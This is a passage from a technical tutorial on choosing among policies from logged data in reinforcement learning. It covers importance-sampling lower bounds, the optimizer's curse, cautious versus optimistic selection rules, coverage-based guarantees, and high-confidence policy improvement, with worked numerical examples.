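For a rare action, $r/p$ is by far the larger term. If the site ran the two policies directly, B's returns would vary less than A's, with a standard deviation of 0.40 against 0.49. But B's width is nine times A's because the current policy rarely takes B.

For now, we assume that each estimate equals the true success rate. These are the 95% bounds and the policy each selection rule chooses. The highest-prediction rule uses only the estimates, the highest-bound rule uses only the bounds, and the constrained rule chooses the policy with the highest estimate among those whose bound is expected to reach 0.52.

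| Records | Bound for A | Bound for C | Bound for B | Highest prediction | Highest bound | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.518 | 0.371 | 0.070 | B | A | none |
| 500 | 0.548 | 0.477 | 0.338 | B | A | A |
| 1,000 | 0.563 | 0.531 | 0.474 | B | A | C |
| 1,500 | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.534 | B | A | B |
| 10,000 | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 | B | B | B |

With 200 records, no candidate's bound reaches the baseline of 0.52. A's bound is the highest but falls 0.002 short, so a site that requires a guaranteed return of at least 0.52 keeps its current policy. With 500 records, only A's bound meets the requirement. With 1,000 records, the bounds for both A and C show an improvement over the baseline, and the constrained rule chooses C because its predicted return is higher. The three rules each choose a different policy at this size, but with 10,000 records they all choose B.

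The crossing formula gives the log sizes at which these changes happen. B's bound overtakes C's at about 1,980 records and A's at about 2,100. C's bound overtakes A's only at about 2,380, when B's is already higher than both, so C never has the highest bound. It never has the highest prediction either. Only the constrained rule chooses C, and it does so for logs of about 850 to 1,360 records, where C's bound has reached the baseline and B's hasn't.

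At 1,000 records, B's estimated return is 0.20 higher than A's, with a standard error of 0.20 on the difference. This is weak evidence that B is better. A's higher bound means only that the site can rule out low values of expected return more firmly for A than for B, and is not evidence that A is better. Someone who wants the better policy and someone who wants to avoid a policy with an expected return below 0.52 can therefore reasonably make different choices from the same log.

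### How far to trust B's numbers

The current policy takes B 2% of the time, so the bound for B at 1,000 records depends on only about 20 of them. The other 980 or so contribute zeros. According to Thomas, statisticians often suggest that a sample mean is close enough to normal once there are 30 samples. This rule of thumb is misleading when almost every sample is zero, even in a log of 1,000 records.

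Each success with B adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 to the estimate, so 16 successes give the correct value of 0.80. The number of successes varies from log to log, with a standard deviation of about 4. About 13% of possible logs have more than 20 successes, which puts the estimated success rate above 100%. The t bound exceeds B's true rate in about 3.6% of logs, less than the nominal 5%. The approximation is conservative here only by luck, and the site shouldn't count on that with so few informative records.

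Part of B's width also comes from the estimator. Ordinary importance sampling gives B a higher estimate when the log happens to contain 25 records of B than when it contains 15, even if the success rate is the same. Since each candidate here always takes one action, the site could ignore the other records and apply an exact binomial bound to the ones that match. The 95% lower bound is then 0.60 for B (16 successes in 20 records) and 0.57 for A (420 successes in 700), and B already has the highest bound at 1,000 records.

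A better method therefore makes the rankings agree on a smaller log, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. With 500 records, B would have 8 successes in 10 and a binomial bound of 0.49, which is below both the baseline and A's bound. The shortcut also works only because these policies are so simple. A policy that mixes actions, or one that makes many decisions in a row, has to weight the records somehow. (The table above uses ordinary importance-weighted returns for this reason.)

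### The optimizer's curse

So far, every estimate has been set to its true value, which real logs don't provide. This is why the highest-prediction rule always picks B, the best policy, and looks like the best of the three rules.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their field was decision analysis, where an analyst scores several projects and recommends the one with the highest score. The argument carries over directly to policies. Write $V_i$ for the true expected return of policy $i$ and $\hat V_i$ for an unbiased estimate of it. Then

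$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_i\big] \;=\; \max_i V_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{chosen}}\big]$$

The first step holds because the highest estimate is at least as large as the estimate of any one policy. The second holds because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because the chosen policy's true return can't exceed the best policy's. So the chosen policy's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true return, and strictly higher whenever noise can change which policy has the highest estimate.

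Each estimate is still correct on average for a policy chosen in advance. The bias comes from choosing the policy after seeing the estimates, because a policy is more likely to rank first when chance variation in the log has raised its estimate.

The effect is larger when the candidates' true values are closer together. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. If all three have the same true value, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the average shortfall is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. Because of an error,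 the original simulation understated the last two shortfalls as 0.22 and 0.05.

Those options all had equally noisy estimates. If two policies have the same true return and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the higher estimate exceeds the true return by $0.40\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}$ on average. This is 0.56 when both standard errors are 1. It rises to 0.72 when they are 0.2 and 1.8, even though their average is still 1.

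Unequal widths also affect which policy ranks first. In a variant of the four-action example, ten rare actions replace B and C. Each has a true success rate of 0.50, and the current policy takes each 2% of the time. It still takes A 70% of the time, and D the remaining 10%. The current policy's expected return is now 0.53. Always taking one of the rare actions would lower it to 0.50, and always taking A is the best choice, with an expected return of 0.60.

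With 1,000 records, A's estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. Each rare action has about 10 successes, with a standard deviation of about 3, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. The highest count among the ten rare actions averages about 15 successes, which gives an estimate of about 0.75. In more than 90% of logs, the highest-prediction rule picks a rare action over A. The chosen action typically has a predicted success rate of about 0.75 but an actual rate of 0.50, which is lower than that of the policy it replaced.

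The highest-bound rule does much better here. A rare action needs about 19 successes before its t bound exceeds A's typical bound of 0.563, and at least one rare action reaches that in fewer than one log in ten. But the curse affects bounds too. In nearly a quarter of logs, at least one of the ten rare actions has a 95% bound above its true rate of 0.50, which is why the constrained rule tests its chosen policy on separate data.

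### Correcting the predictions instead

One can also try to remove the curse from the predictions themselves. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The selector starts with a view of how good policies usually are and moves each estimate towards it, with noisier estimates moving further. If true returns are normally distributed around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $m$ has standard error $e$, the adjusted estimate is

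$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

In the original example with 1,000 records, adjusting the estimates with $\mu$ = 0.52 and $\tau$ = 0.15 lowers B's from 0.80 to 0.62 and C's from 0.66 to 0.63, while A's stays close to 0.60. C now has the highest prediction, even though no guarantee was required. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate of the chosen policy is also correct on average, regardless of how the policy was chosen.

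The right value of $\tau$ is hard to know. With $\tau$ = 0.20 instead of 0.15, B's adjusted estimate is 0.66 and C's is 0.64, so B is first again. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates $\tau$ from the candidates' scores, which works better with fifty candidates than with three. A post on a statistics blog, also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), notes that its author's article on decision trees used the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

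Other corrections don't need a prior. SciTechDaily describes estimators by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey that are equally likely to overestimate and underestimate the value of the selected option. The researchers tried them on JOBSTART, a job-training experiment in which one site looked successful and was chosen for replication, but the replication gave disappointing results. These estimators estimate how good the chosen policy is likely to be, but they don't by themselves show that somebody should have chosen a different one.

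### When unbiased estimates favour the worse policy

The optimizer's curse makes the policy with the highest predicted return look better than it is. When the predictions come from importance sampling, that policy is also often not the best one.

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method *fair* if, whenever it chooses a policy, it is at least as likely to choose the best one as any other. This sense of fairness has nothing to do with treating people equally. With two candidates, a fair method picks the better one at least half the time. This sounds like a low standard, but unbiased estimates do not guarantee it.

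Estimates that are right on average can still favor the worse policy most of the time. Suppose one policy always returns 0.3, and another returns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 0.4, but if the selector runs each policy once and compares the results, the first wins 60% of the time.

Importance sampling makes this much worse. In the four-action example, with up to 42 records, at least half of all possible logs contain no success with B. B's estimate is then zero, so the estimates alone give no reason to pick it.

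Long trajectories create the same problem in a log of any practical size, not just one with forty-two records. Doroudi and colleagues consider a task with 50 decisions between two actions, where only one exact sequence of actions earns anything. If the behaviour policy picks at random, the log must contain more than 10¹⁴ trajectories before the policy that follows this sequence wins even half of its comparisons with the behaviour policy.

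A less extreme example uses a chain of ten positions. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move left, which earns 1 and returns it to the start, or right, which earns nothing until it reaches the far end. There, each further right move earns 10. The behaviour policy moves at random. A short-sighted policy goes left 99% of the time, and a far-sighted one goes right 99% of the time. These rules give expected returns of about 198 for the short-sighted policy and 1,730 for the far-sighted one, nearly nine times as much.

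With 1,000 trajectories, ordinary importance sampling gave the short-sighted policy the higher estimate around 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so around 95% of the time. The two policies are equally far from the behaviour policy and their importance weights have the same distribution, so better coverage in the logged data doesn't explain the short-sighted policy's higher estimates.

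The sizes of the weights help explain the result. A random trajectory has roughly 100 moves in each direction, and every move that a policy would rarely make multiplies the trajectory's weight by 0.02. Even the largest weight among 1,000 trajectories is typically below 10⁻⁸⁰, so both ordinary estimates are practically zero and comparing them is meaningless. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is roughly the return of the trajectory with the largest weight. For the far-sighted policy, this is the trajectory with the most right moves. It usually has too few long runs of right moves to earn much at the far end, and it has fewer left moves than the others, so its return is low.

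A lower bound would at least prevent the wrong choice here. With ordinary estimates this close to zero, neither policy's bound would come near the random policy's expected return of about 102. But the site would keep the random policy, although both candidates are better. Doroudi and colleagues point out that the same log is enough to build a model of the chain that recommends going right. Importance sampling can't use the chain's structure because it treats each trajectory as a whole and assumes almost nothing about how the task works.

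The same paper shows that importance sampling can favour policies that do well on short trajectories. In its example, half of the users make 2 decisions and half make 80. One policy does well with the first group and the other with the second. When Doroudi and colleagues ran the policies directly, the median estimates of their returns were 1.39 and 39.52. The median importance sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.010, which reversed the ranking. The long trajectories nearly always have negligible weights, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the short ones. This matters for any service that people can leave when they like, because a bad policy may make them leave early.

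Doroudi and colleagues' remedy is to compute a weighted estimate separately for each trajectory length and then combine the estimates according to how common each length is. In this example, the new estimator always led to the same choice as running the policies directly would have. If the policy affects how long people stay, the selector also has to estimate how common each length would be. The heuristic they use for this worked reasonably well in a second simulation, but in one setting it still selected the worse policy more than half the time.

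They also prove a condition under which ordinary importance sampling is fair. For returns that can't be negative, let $w_i$ be the largest possible weight for policy $i$ and $G_i$ its largest possible return. The comparison is fair if

$$w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 \le |V_1 - V_2|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}$$

For A and B in the four-action example, the left side is 1.43 + 50 = 51.43 and the difference in true returns is 0.20. The condition therefore requires about 23,000 records to guarantee that B beats A at least half the time. Far fewer are needed in practice, since B has the higher estimate in more than 80% of logs with 1,000 records. The condition overstates the number because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. Applying the condition also requires guessing the difference between the two policies' true returns, which is what the selector is trying to find out.

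Doroudi and colleagues avoid this guess with a second algorithm, which bounds the difference between the two estimates. It chooses a policy only if the difference is larger than its margin of error, and otherwise returns "No Fair Comparison". They expect both algorithms to make no choice in many cases, because the inequalities used in them are so loose.

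## Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound

The highest-bound rule chooses the candidate with the highest lower bound. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *pessimism*. A short proof limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than any other candidate, but it doesn't show that a less cautious rule would do worse.

### The proof

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the rule chooses and $\pi$ any other candidate. The *shortfall* against $\pi$ is $V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi)$, the expected return that the site gives up by running $\hat\pi$ instead. (Researchers call this regret when $\pi$ is the best candidate.)

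The argument has two premises. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the lower bounds hold at once, so that no candidate's bound exceeds its true expected return. And the chosen policy has the highest bound. Then

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi) - B(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi) - B(\pi)$$

The first step holds because the chosen policy's bound is no higher than its return, and the second because $\pi$'s bound is no higher than the chosen policy's bound. The right-hand side is $\pi$'s return minus its bound. Jiang and Xie give this argument for choosing among single actions and note that it applies much more broadly.

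The guarantee compares the chosen policy with every candidate $\pi$. If the log is enough to estimate the best policy's return accurately, the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best. If only the second-best policy's return can be estimated accurately, the chosen policy is nearly as good as that one. The current policy can also be a candidate, and because its importance weights are all 1, its bound is usually close to its return. The rule is therefore unlikely to choose a policy much worse than the current one.

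The highest-prediction rule has a weaker guarantee. Its choice has the highest estimate, so $\hat V(\pi) \le \hat V(\hat\pi)$, and therefore

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The second bracket is the overestimate of the chosen policy's return, which the optimizer's curse tends to make large. Suppose the estimate for each policy $\pi$ is within $b(\pi)$ of its true return, and the lower bound is the estimate minus $b(\pi)$. The policy with the highest lower bound then falls short of any candidate $\pi$ by at most $2b(\pi)$. For the policy with the highest estimate, the shortfall is at most $b(\pi)$ plus the largest $b$ of any candidate, because the chosen policy may be a bad one with a very noisy estimate.

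The first premise requires more than an ordinary 95% bound for each policy, because we choose a policy after comparing all the bounds. The simplest fix is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For the Student's t bound with a large log, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 for one policy to 2.13 for three and 3.89 for a thousand. The multiplier grows slowly, but the larger values rely on the far tail of the normal approximation, where long-tailed weights cause the largest errors.

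### Cautious, neutral and optimistic rules

A better guarantee doesn't prove that a rule performs better, because a rule's actual shortfall can be far below its guarantee. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared cautious rules with their alternatives in the simplest setting. There is one situation and there are $k$ actions, and the log has $n_i$ rewards for action $i$. A rule computes an index for each action and takes the action with the highest index:

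$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the average logged reward of action $i$, and a confidence interval for its true mean is $\hat\mu_i \pm \beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ with $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$. Setting α to −β chooses the action with the highest lower bound, and setting it to 0 chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Setting it to β chooses the one with the highest upper bound, which is an optimistic rule. Optimism is standard for systems that can collect more data, because they learn from trying uncertain actions, but it seems a strange choice for a fixed log.

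Xiao and colleagues first compare rules by their worst-case expected shortfall against the best action, for fixed counts $n_i$, over all reward distributions with means between 0 and 1 and limited noise. For every rule, this shortfall is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count of the least-tried action. With a suitable δ, every α from −β to β achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so cautious, neutral and optimistic rules are all "minimax optimal" in this sense. The worst case for each of them depends on the least-tried action, about which the log contains too little data.

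A calculation with two actions shows how differently the rules can behave. Suppose action 1 has 100 records and action 2 has 10, rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and δ = 0.05. The cautious rule then takes action 2 only if its average is at least 0.59 higher than action 1's. The optimistic rule takes it unless its average is at least 0.59 lower. These are the expected shortfalls:

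| Rule | Action 2 is better by 0.5 | Action 2 is worse by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (α = −β) | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| Neutral (α = 0) | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Optimistic (α = β) | 0.0003 | 0.30 |

The logarithmic factor also hides a sizeable difference in this example. Over all gaps between the two actions, the shortfall of the neutral rule, which picks the highest prediction, never exceeds 0.056, while the cautious rule's reaches 0.30. Someone who cared only about the worst case would therefore prefer the neutral rule here.

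### No rule is best on every problem

When a system can keep collecting data, some rules do nearly as well on each problem as the best sensible rule for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do this with a fixed log. For any rule, there is a problem where its shortfall is larger than that of some other minimax optimal rule by a factor that grows without limit as the log grows.

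Their proof uses a pair of problems like the two columns of the table. A rule that favours one action does extremely well in the problem where that action is better. No single rule can do that well in both problems, because the log can't be used to determine which action to favour. The neutral rule is the best compromise.

This result concerns ratios, so it can hold even when the actual difference between the rules is tiny. In the proof, the two actions' means differ by at least 0.5, and both counts grow. With 100 records for each action, the problems in the proof have means of 0 and 1, and the neutral rule picks the wrong action less than once in a trillion logs. A leaning rule would err even less often, but the difference would be too small to notice in practice. The result rules out one way of ranking the rules, but it doesn't show that the choice between them matters much when data are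 plentiful.

### When caution wins and when it loses

The differences matter when the log covers some actions well and others badly. Number the actions from best to worst, and write $\Delta_i$ for how much worse action $i$ is than the best. Leaving out a small term for the failure probability, Xiao and colleagues derive these limits on the expected shortfall:

$$\text{cautious:}\quad \min_i \left(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\tfrac{8}{n_i}\ln\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\right)$$

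$$\text{optimistic:}\quad \min_i \left(\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{n_j}\ln\tfrac{k}{\delta}}\right)$$

The cautious rule does well if the log has many records of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well if, for at least one good action, the log has many records of every worse action. The corresponding limit for the neutral rule is small only when both conditions hold for the same action.

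The cautious rule does worse than the optimistic rule when the current policy has tried the bad actions often and the good ones rarely. The cautious rule then chooses the best of the bad actions, because there is enough data to guarantee its return, while the optimistic rule chooses one of the rarely tried actions, all of which are good. If the current policy instead mostly takes good actions, the cautious rule chooses one of those and the optimistic rule chooses an untried bad one.

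Xiao and colleagues argue that the case against caution is rarer. Suppose the log has unlimited data on $m$ of the $k$ actions and a single record of each of the others, and that chance decides which $m$ actions these are. Their Proposition 1 says that the cautious rule then has the smaller limit with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is because the best well-tried action determines the cautious rule's limit, and the worst barely tried action determines the optimistic rule's. The optimistic rule has the smaller limit only if every well-tried action is worse than every barely tried one. With ten actions, five of them well tried, this is true in one of the 252 possible arrangements. With two actions, one of them well tried, it is true in one of two, so caution has no advantage.

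Proposition 1 compares upper limits on shortfalls instead of the shortfalls themselves, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. They used 100 actions with mean rewards spaced 0.01 apart, starting from 1, and normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1. The cautious rule did best when the best action, or the tenth best, accounted for 30% of the records and the rest were split equally among the other actions. The optimistic rule did best when the best action accounted for only 0.01% of the records, and also when the ten best actions were all very rare.

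They then drew many problems at random, with a half or a quarter of the actions well tried. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which the cautious rule beat both alternatives quickly approached 1. But real logs aren't drawn at random. If the current policy is at all good, its frequent actions are better than average, which favours the cautious rule even more. If the organisation adopted its policy for reasons unrelated to return, such as cost or habit, the frequent actions may well be among the worst.

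### A criterion that favours caution

Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion under which the cautious rule does better than the optimistic and neutral rules. It divides a rule's shortfall on each problem by a measure of how hard it is to estimate the best action's mean when the best action is already known. For the cautious rule, this ratio is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the number of entries in the log. For the optimistic and neutral rules, there are sequences of logs on which the ratio grows faster than any bound of that form.

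This comes close to restating the original proof, which limits the shortfall by the uncertainty about the comparison policy. Under the criterion, a large shortfall counts for less when the best action has few records, which is when caution does badly. Someone who thinks the site should find good options among its rarely tried actions has no reason to accept this weighting. Xiao and colleagues say that the result only characterises pessimism and doesn't contradict their finding that no rule is best everywhere.

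An older justification comes from economics. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a decision maker whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must judge each option by its worst plausible expected value. But one of those axioms is aversion to uncertainty, so the theorem won't persuade anyone who doubts that caution is right.

### When the log already favours the best action

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, classify logs by how well they cover the best policy, using a number $C^*$. For each pair of a situation and an action, they divide how often the pair occurs under the best policy by how often it occurs in the log, and $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. With one situation, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the probability that the current policy takes the best action, so it is 1 if the current policy always takes that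 action and 50 if it does so 2% of the time.

They ask whether the highest-bound rule achieves the smallest possible worst-case shortfall for each value of $C^*$ without taking $C^*$ as an input. The table leaves out constants and logarithms. $N$ is the number of records and $S$ the number of situations.

| Problem | Shortfall of the highest-bound rule | Best possible? |
|---|---|---|
| One situation, $C^* \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | Yes |
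| One situation, $C^* < 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | No |
| Two or more situations, one decision | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ | Yes, for every $C^*$ |
| Many decisions in sequence, $C^*$ above about 1.1 | $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$ | Yes, apart from the dependence on the horizon |

The exception in the second row arises because the current policy takes the best action more than half the time. In that case, one can ignore the rewards and choose the most frequent action. If the policy takes the best action 80% of the time, the chance that this action isn't the most frequent in 100 records is below one in a billion. The highest-bound rule's guarantee is still around 0.11, ignoring constant factors. But choosing by frequency requires knowing beforehand that the current policy takes the best action more than half the time. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the highest-bound rule can't be optimal over the whole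 range of $C^*$ without such knowledge.

These results are consistent with the finding that neutral and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal, because the two cover different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow the best action to be the one with the fewest records. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems where the log covers the best action to the degree that $C^*$ specifies, which excludes the cases where the cautious rule does worst.

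For sequences of decisions, they left a gap when $C^*$ is slightly above 1. The lower limit on what any rule can achieve depends on $C^* - 1$, while their guarantee depends on $C^*$. They conjectured that the cautious method is optimal there too. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present a sharper guarantee for a cautious method that doesn't need to know $C^*$. It finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of records proportional to

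$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithms, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. This matches the worst-case limit in its dependence on the horizon as well. It still contains $C^*$ rather than $C^* - 1$, so it doesn't by itself settle the conjecture.

### Caution about policies and caution about value functions

The highest-bound rule needs a bound for each whole policy. With many decisions in sequence, there are far too many policies to bound one by one. The method that Chen and colleagues analyse applies caution to a *value function* instead. A value function gives the expected future reward after taking each action in each situation. The method starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly updates

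$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;-\; b(s,a),\; 0 \,\Big\}$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\hat P$ is the logged frequency with which each next situation followed. The penalty $b(s,a)$ is large when the log has few records of action $a$ in situation $s$. The final policy takes the action with the highest value in each situation. Penalties also lower the values of earlier actions, so an action that leads to poorly covered situations gets a low value too.

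A simple penalty depends only on the number of records. The penalty used in the guarantee above is also smaller when the possible next situations have similar values, because a mistake about which one follows then has little effect on the estimated return.

Jiang and Xie describe a way to apply caution to whole policies without listing bounds by hand. A policy's true value function must be consistent, meaning that the value now equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For each policy, the method starts with a set of value functions chosen in advance and keeps those that are nearly consistent with the log. The policy's lower bound is the lowest expected return that any of these functions implies, and the method chooses the policy with the highest bound.

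This guarantee again depends only on how well the log covers the comparison policy, while the guarantee for the highest-prediction rule depends on the worst coverage of any candidate. If each of the 1,024 sequences of ten choices between two actions leads to a different state, some candidate has a coverage ratio of at least 1,024 whatever the log contains. A comparison policy that generated half the log has a ratio of about 2. Since the guarantees are proportional to the square root of the ratio, the one for the highest-prediction rule is at least 22 times looser.

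The assumptions are also weaker for policies the site won't compare against. The set only has to contain such a policy's true value function, which keeps the lower bound valid. The stronger assumptions that make a bound tight apply only to the comparison policy.

Knowing the value function well isn't always enough to choose a policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves this for methods that use only plausible values of the *best* policy. In the paper's example, the first choice is between actions u and v. One leads to place A through a large group of intermediate situations, and the other leads to place B through a different large group. The best action at B is z, which the log covers. The best action at A is either x or y, and the log contains neither.

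The safe plan is to go to B and take z, but the site doesn't know whether u or v leads to B. Every intermediate situation has the same value, 1, so the site can't use a correct value function to tell which group a situation belongs to. The action that leads to B also earns slightly more immediately, by an amount Δ, but detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/Δ² records. The site could instead wait until the same intermediate situation appears in two useful records, which takes a number of records about equal to the square root of the number of situations. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million situations, either method takes on the order of 10,000 records, even though there are only four possible value functions and the log covers the best policy well.

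Liu and colleagues therefore split the shortfall into two parts. *Estimation error* measures how far the plausible value functions are from the truth along the best policy's path. *Decision complexity* measures how badly even the best-chosen policy could do in the worst plausible world. A site can reduce estimation error and still face a hard decision. A clear gap between the best and next-best actions in every situation is one condition that keeps the decision easy. In the example, this corresponds to a large Δ.

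This result is consistent with the guarantee for bounds on whole policies. Jiang and Xie assume that the set contains the value function of every candidate policy, while Liu and colleagues assume only that it contains the best policy's. The weaker assumption provides less information about the other policies, which makes it harder to tell which policy is safe.

Liu and colleagues' method also differs slightly from choosing the highest lower bound, since it limits the worst shortfall instead of the worst return. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with two actions. Suppose we can infer from the log that action 1 earns between 0.5 and 0.7, and action 2 between 0.3 and 0.9. Action 1 has the higher lower bound, guaranteeing 0.5. But either action could fall 0.4 short of the other, because action 1 might earn 0.5 when action 2 earns 0.9, and action 2 might earn 0.3 when action 1 earns 0.7.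 Tossing a coin between them limits the expected shortfall to 0.2, but guarantees an expected return of only 0.4.

### Choosing a policy for mountain car

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tried the highest-bound rule on mountain car with a log from a policy that moves at random. They trained a policy on part of the log and mixed it with the random policy in ten proportions, from no mixing to 90% random. They repeated this for four ways of splitting the log, which gave 40 candidates. For each candidate, they used the remaining data to compute

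$$\hat V - C\sigma$$

where $\hat V$ is the estimated return, σ is its standard error and $C$ sets the amount of caution. They chose the candidate with the highest score. If no score exceeded the random policy's return, they kept the random policy.

They compared two estimators. One was a form of importance sampling that weights each reward only by the actions up to that point. The other was their doubly robust estimator for sequences, which works backwards from the last step:

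$$\hat V_t = \hat v(s_t) + w_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

A fitted model predicts a value $\hat q$ for the logged action and an average value $\hat v$ over the new policy's actions. The weight $w_t$ is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. It multiplies only the model's error, so a large weight does less harm when the model is accurate. If the model is fitted on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is inaccurate. In the experiment, the part of the log used to produce the candidate policies could serve as this separate data.

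The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements over the random policy than importance sampling did, because it allowed the rule to choose policies that differed more from the random one. With importance sampling, the lower bounds of very different policies were too low for the rule to choose them.

Both estimators did best with $C = 0$, which means no caution. Jiang and Li explain that the trained policies were mostly good, so choosing without caution gave the highest return. To check that the doubly robust estimator's advantage didn't come only from taking more risk, they repeated the experiment with policies trained to *minimise* the return. This time a lower $C$ made the rule less safe, as expected. With 5,000 trajectories and the same $C$, the doubly robust estimator was about as safe as importance sampling, or safer.

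Mountain car is a favourable case for this estimator because the car's movements contain no randomness. A good model removes the variation that comes from the current policy's choice of actions, but not the variation in rewards or in what happens next. Clicks are much less predictable, so for the rarest candidate in the four-action example, even a perfect model would only reduce the standard deviation from 6.27 to 2.83.

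The experiment also didn't correct for the number of candidates. If $C$ = 1.645 gives a 95% bound for one policy, dividing δ equally among 40 policies raises the required $C$ to about 3.02 for all the bounds to hold at once. Many of the candidates are similar, so the required $C$ is probably lower, but scores with a fixed $C$ still don't have the same confidence level as they would for a single policy.

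### Letting the data set the amount of caution

In the mountain car experiments, the best $C$ depended on whether the candidates were good or bad, which a site doesn't know in advance. The worst-case theory doesn't give a value either. Xiao and colleagues note that their minimax result still holds if each action has its own α between −β and β.

One of their proofs contains a Bayesian rule that changes its degree of caution with the data. Suppose that one action has a mean reward of $m$, all the others have a mean of 0, and each action is equally likely to be the good one. Rewards again have standard deviation 1. The action most likely to be the good one is then the one with the highest

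$$n_i\left(\hat\mu_i - \frac{m}{2}\right)$$

More records raise the score when the average is above $m/2$ and lower it when the average is below. So the rule is cautious when the well-tried actions look good and optimistic when they look bad.

If $m$ = 0.5 and the log has 100 records of action 1 and 10 of action 2, averages of 0.35 and 0.60 give scores of 10 and 3.5. The rule chooses action 1 despite its lower average, with odds of about 26 to 1 in its favour. Averages of 0.10 and 0 give scores of −15 and −2.5, and the rule chooses action 2 despite its lower average, with odds of about 500 to 1. In the second case, the 100 records nearly rule out action 1, while the 10 records are only weak evidence about action 2. The highest-bound rule would choose action 1 in both cases.

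Smith and Winkler's adjustment has a similar effect without assuming only one good action. It can handle the case where a cautious choice does worse, because it gives a rarely tried policy a score near that of a typical policy, even when every well-tried policy is worse.

Unlike a valid lower bound, these scores are reliable only if the prior is. If a site's current policy came from years of testing, its rare actions are probably worse than its common ones, and under a prior that reflects this, the Bayesian rule again tends to choose common actions. There is less reason to expect this if the current policy has never been seriously compared with alternatives.

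## Choosing the best prediction among policies expected to pass a safety test

The highest-bound rule favors policies with narrow bounds even when several candidates already have bounds above the level the site needs. The constrained rule uses the bound only to decide which policies qualify, then chooses the qualifying policy with the highest predicted return. This is why it chose C over A with 1,000 records in the four-action example.

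Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm around this rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user supplies a log, a baseline and δ. The algorithm has probability at most δ of returning a policy whose expected return is below the baseline.

### The algorithm line by line

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Using only the training set, search for the policy with the highest score. This policy is the candidate.
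3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test set.
4. If the bound is at least the baseline, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For the score in line 2, write $V_0$ for the baseline, $\hat V(\pi)$ for the predicted return and $m$ for the number of trajectories in the test set. $\hat B_m(\pi)$ is the predicted lower bound, a forecast of the bound that the test set will give. The score is

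$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \hat V(\pi) & \text{if } \hat B_m(\pi) \ge V_0 \\ \hat B_m(\pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first branch applies to policies whose forecast reaches the baseline, and it ranks them by predicted return alone. How far a policy's forecast exceeds the baseline doesn't affect its rank.

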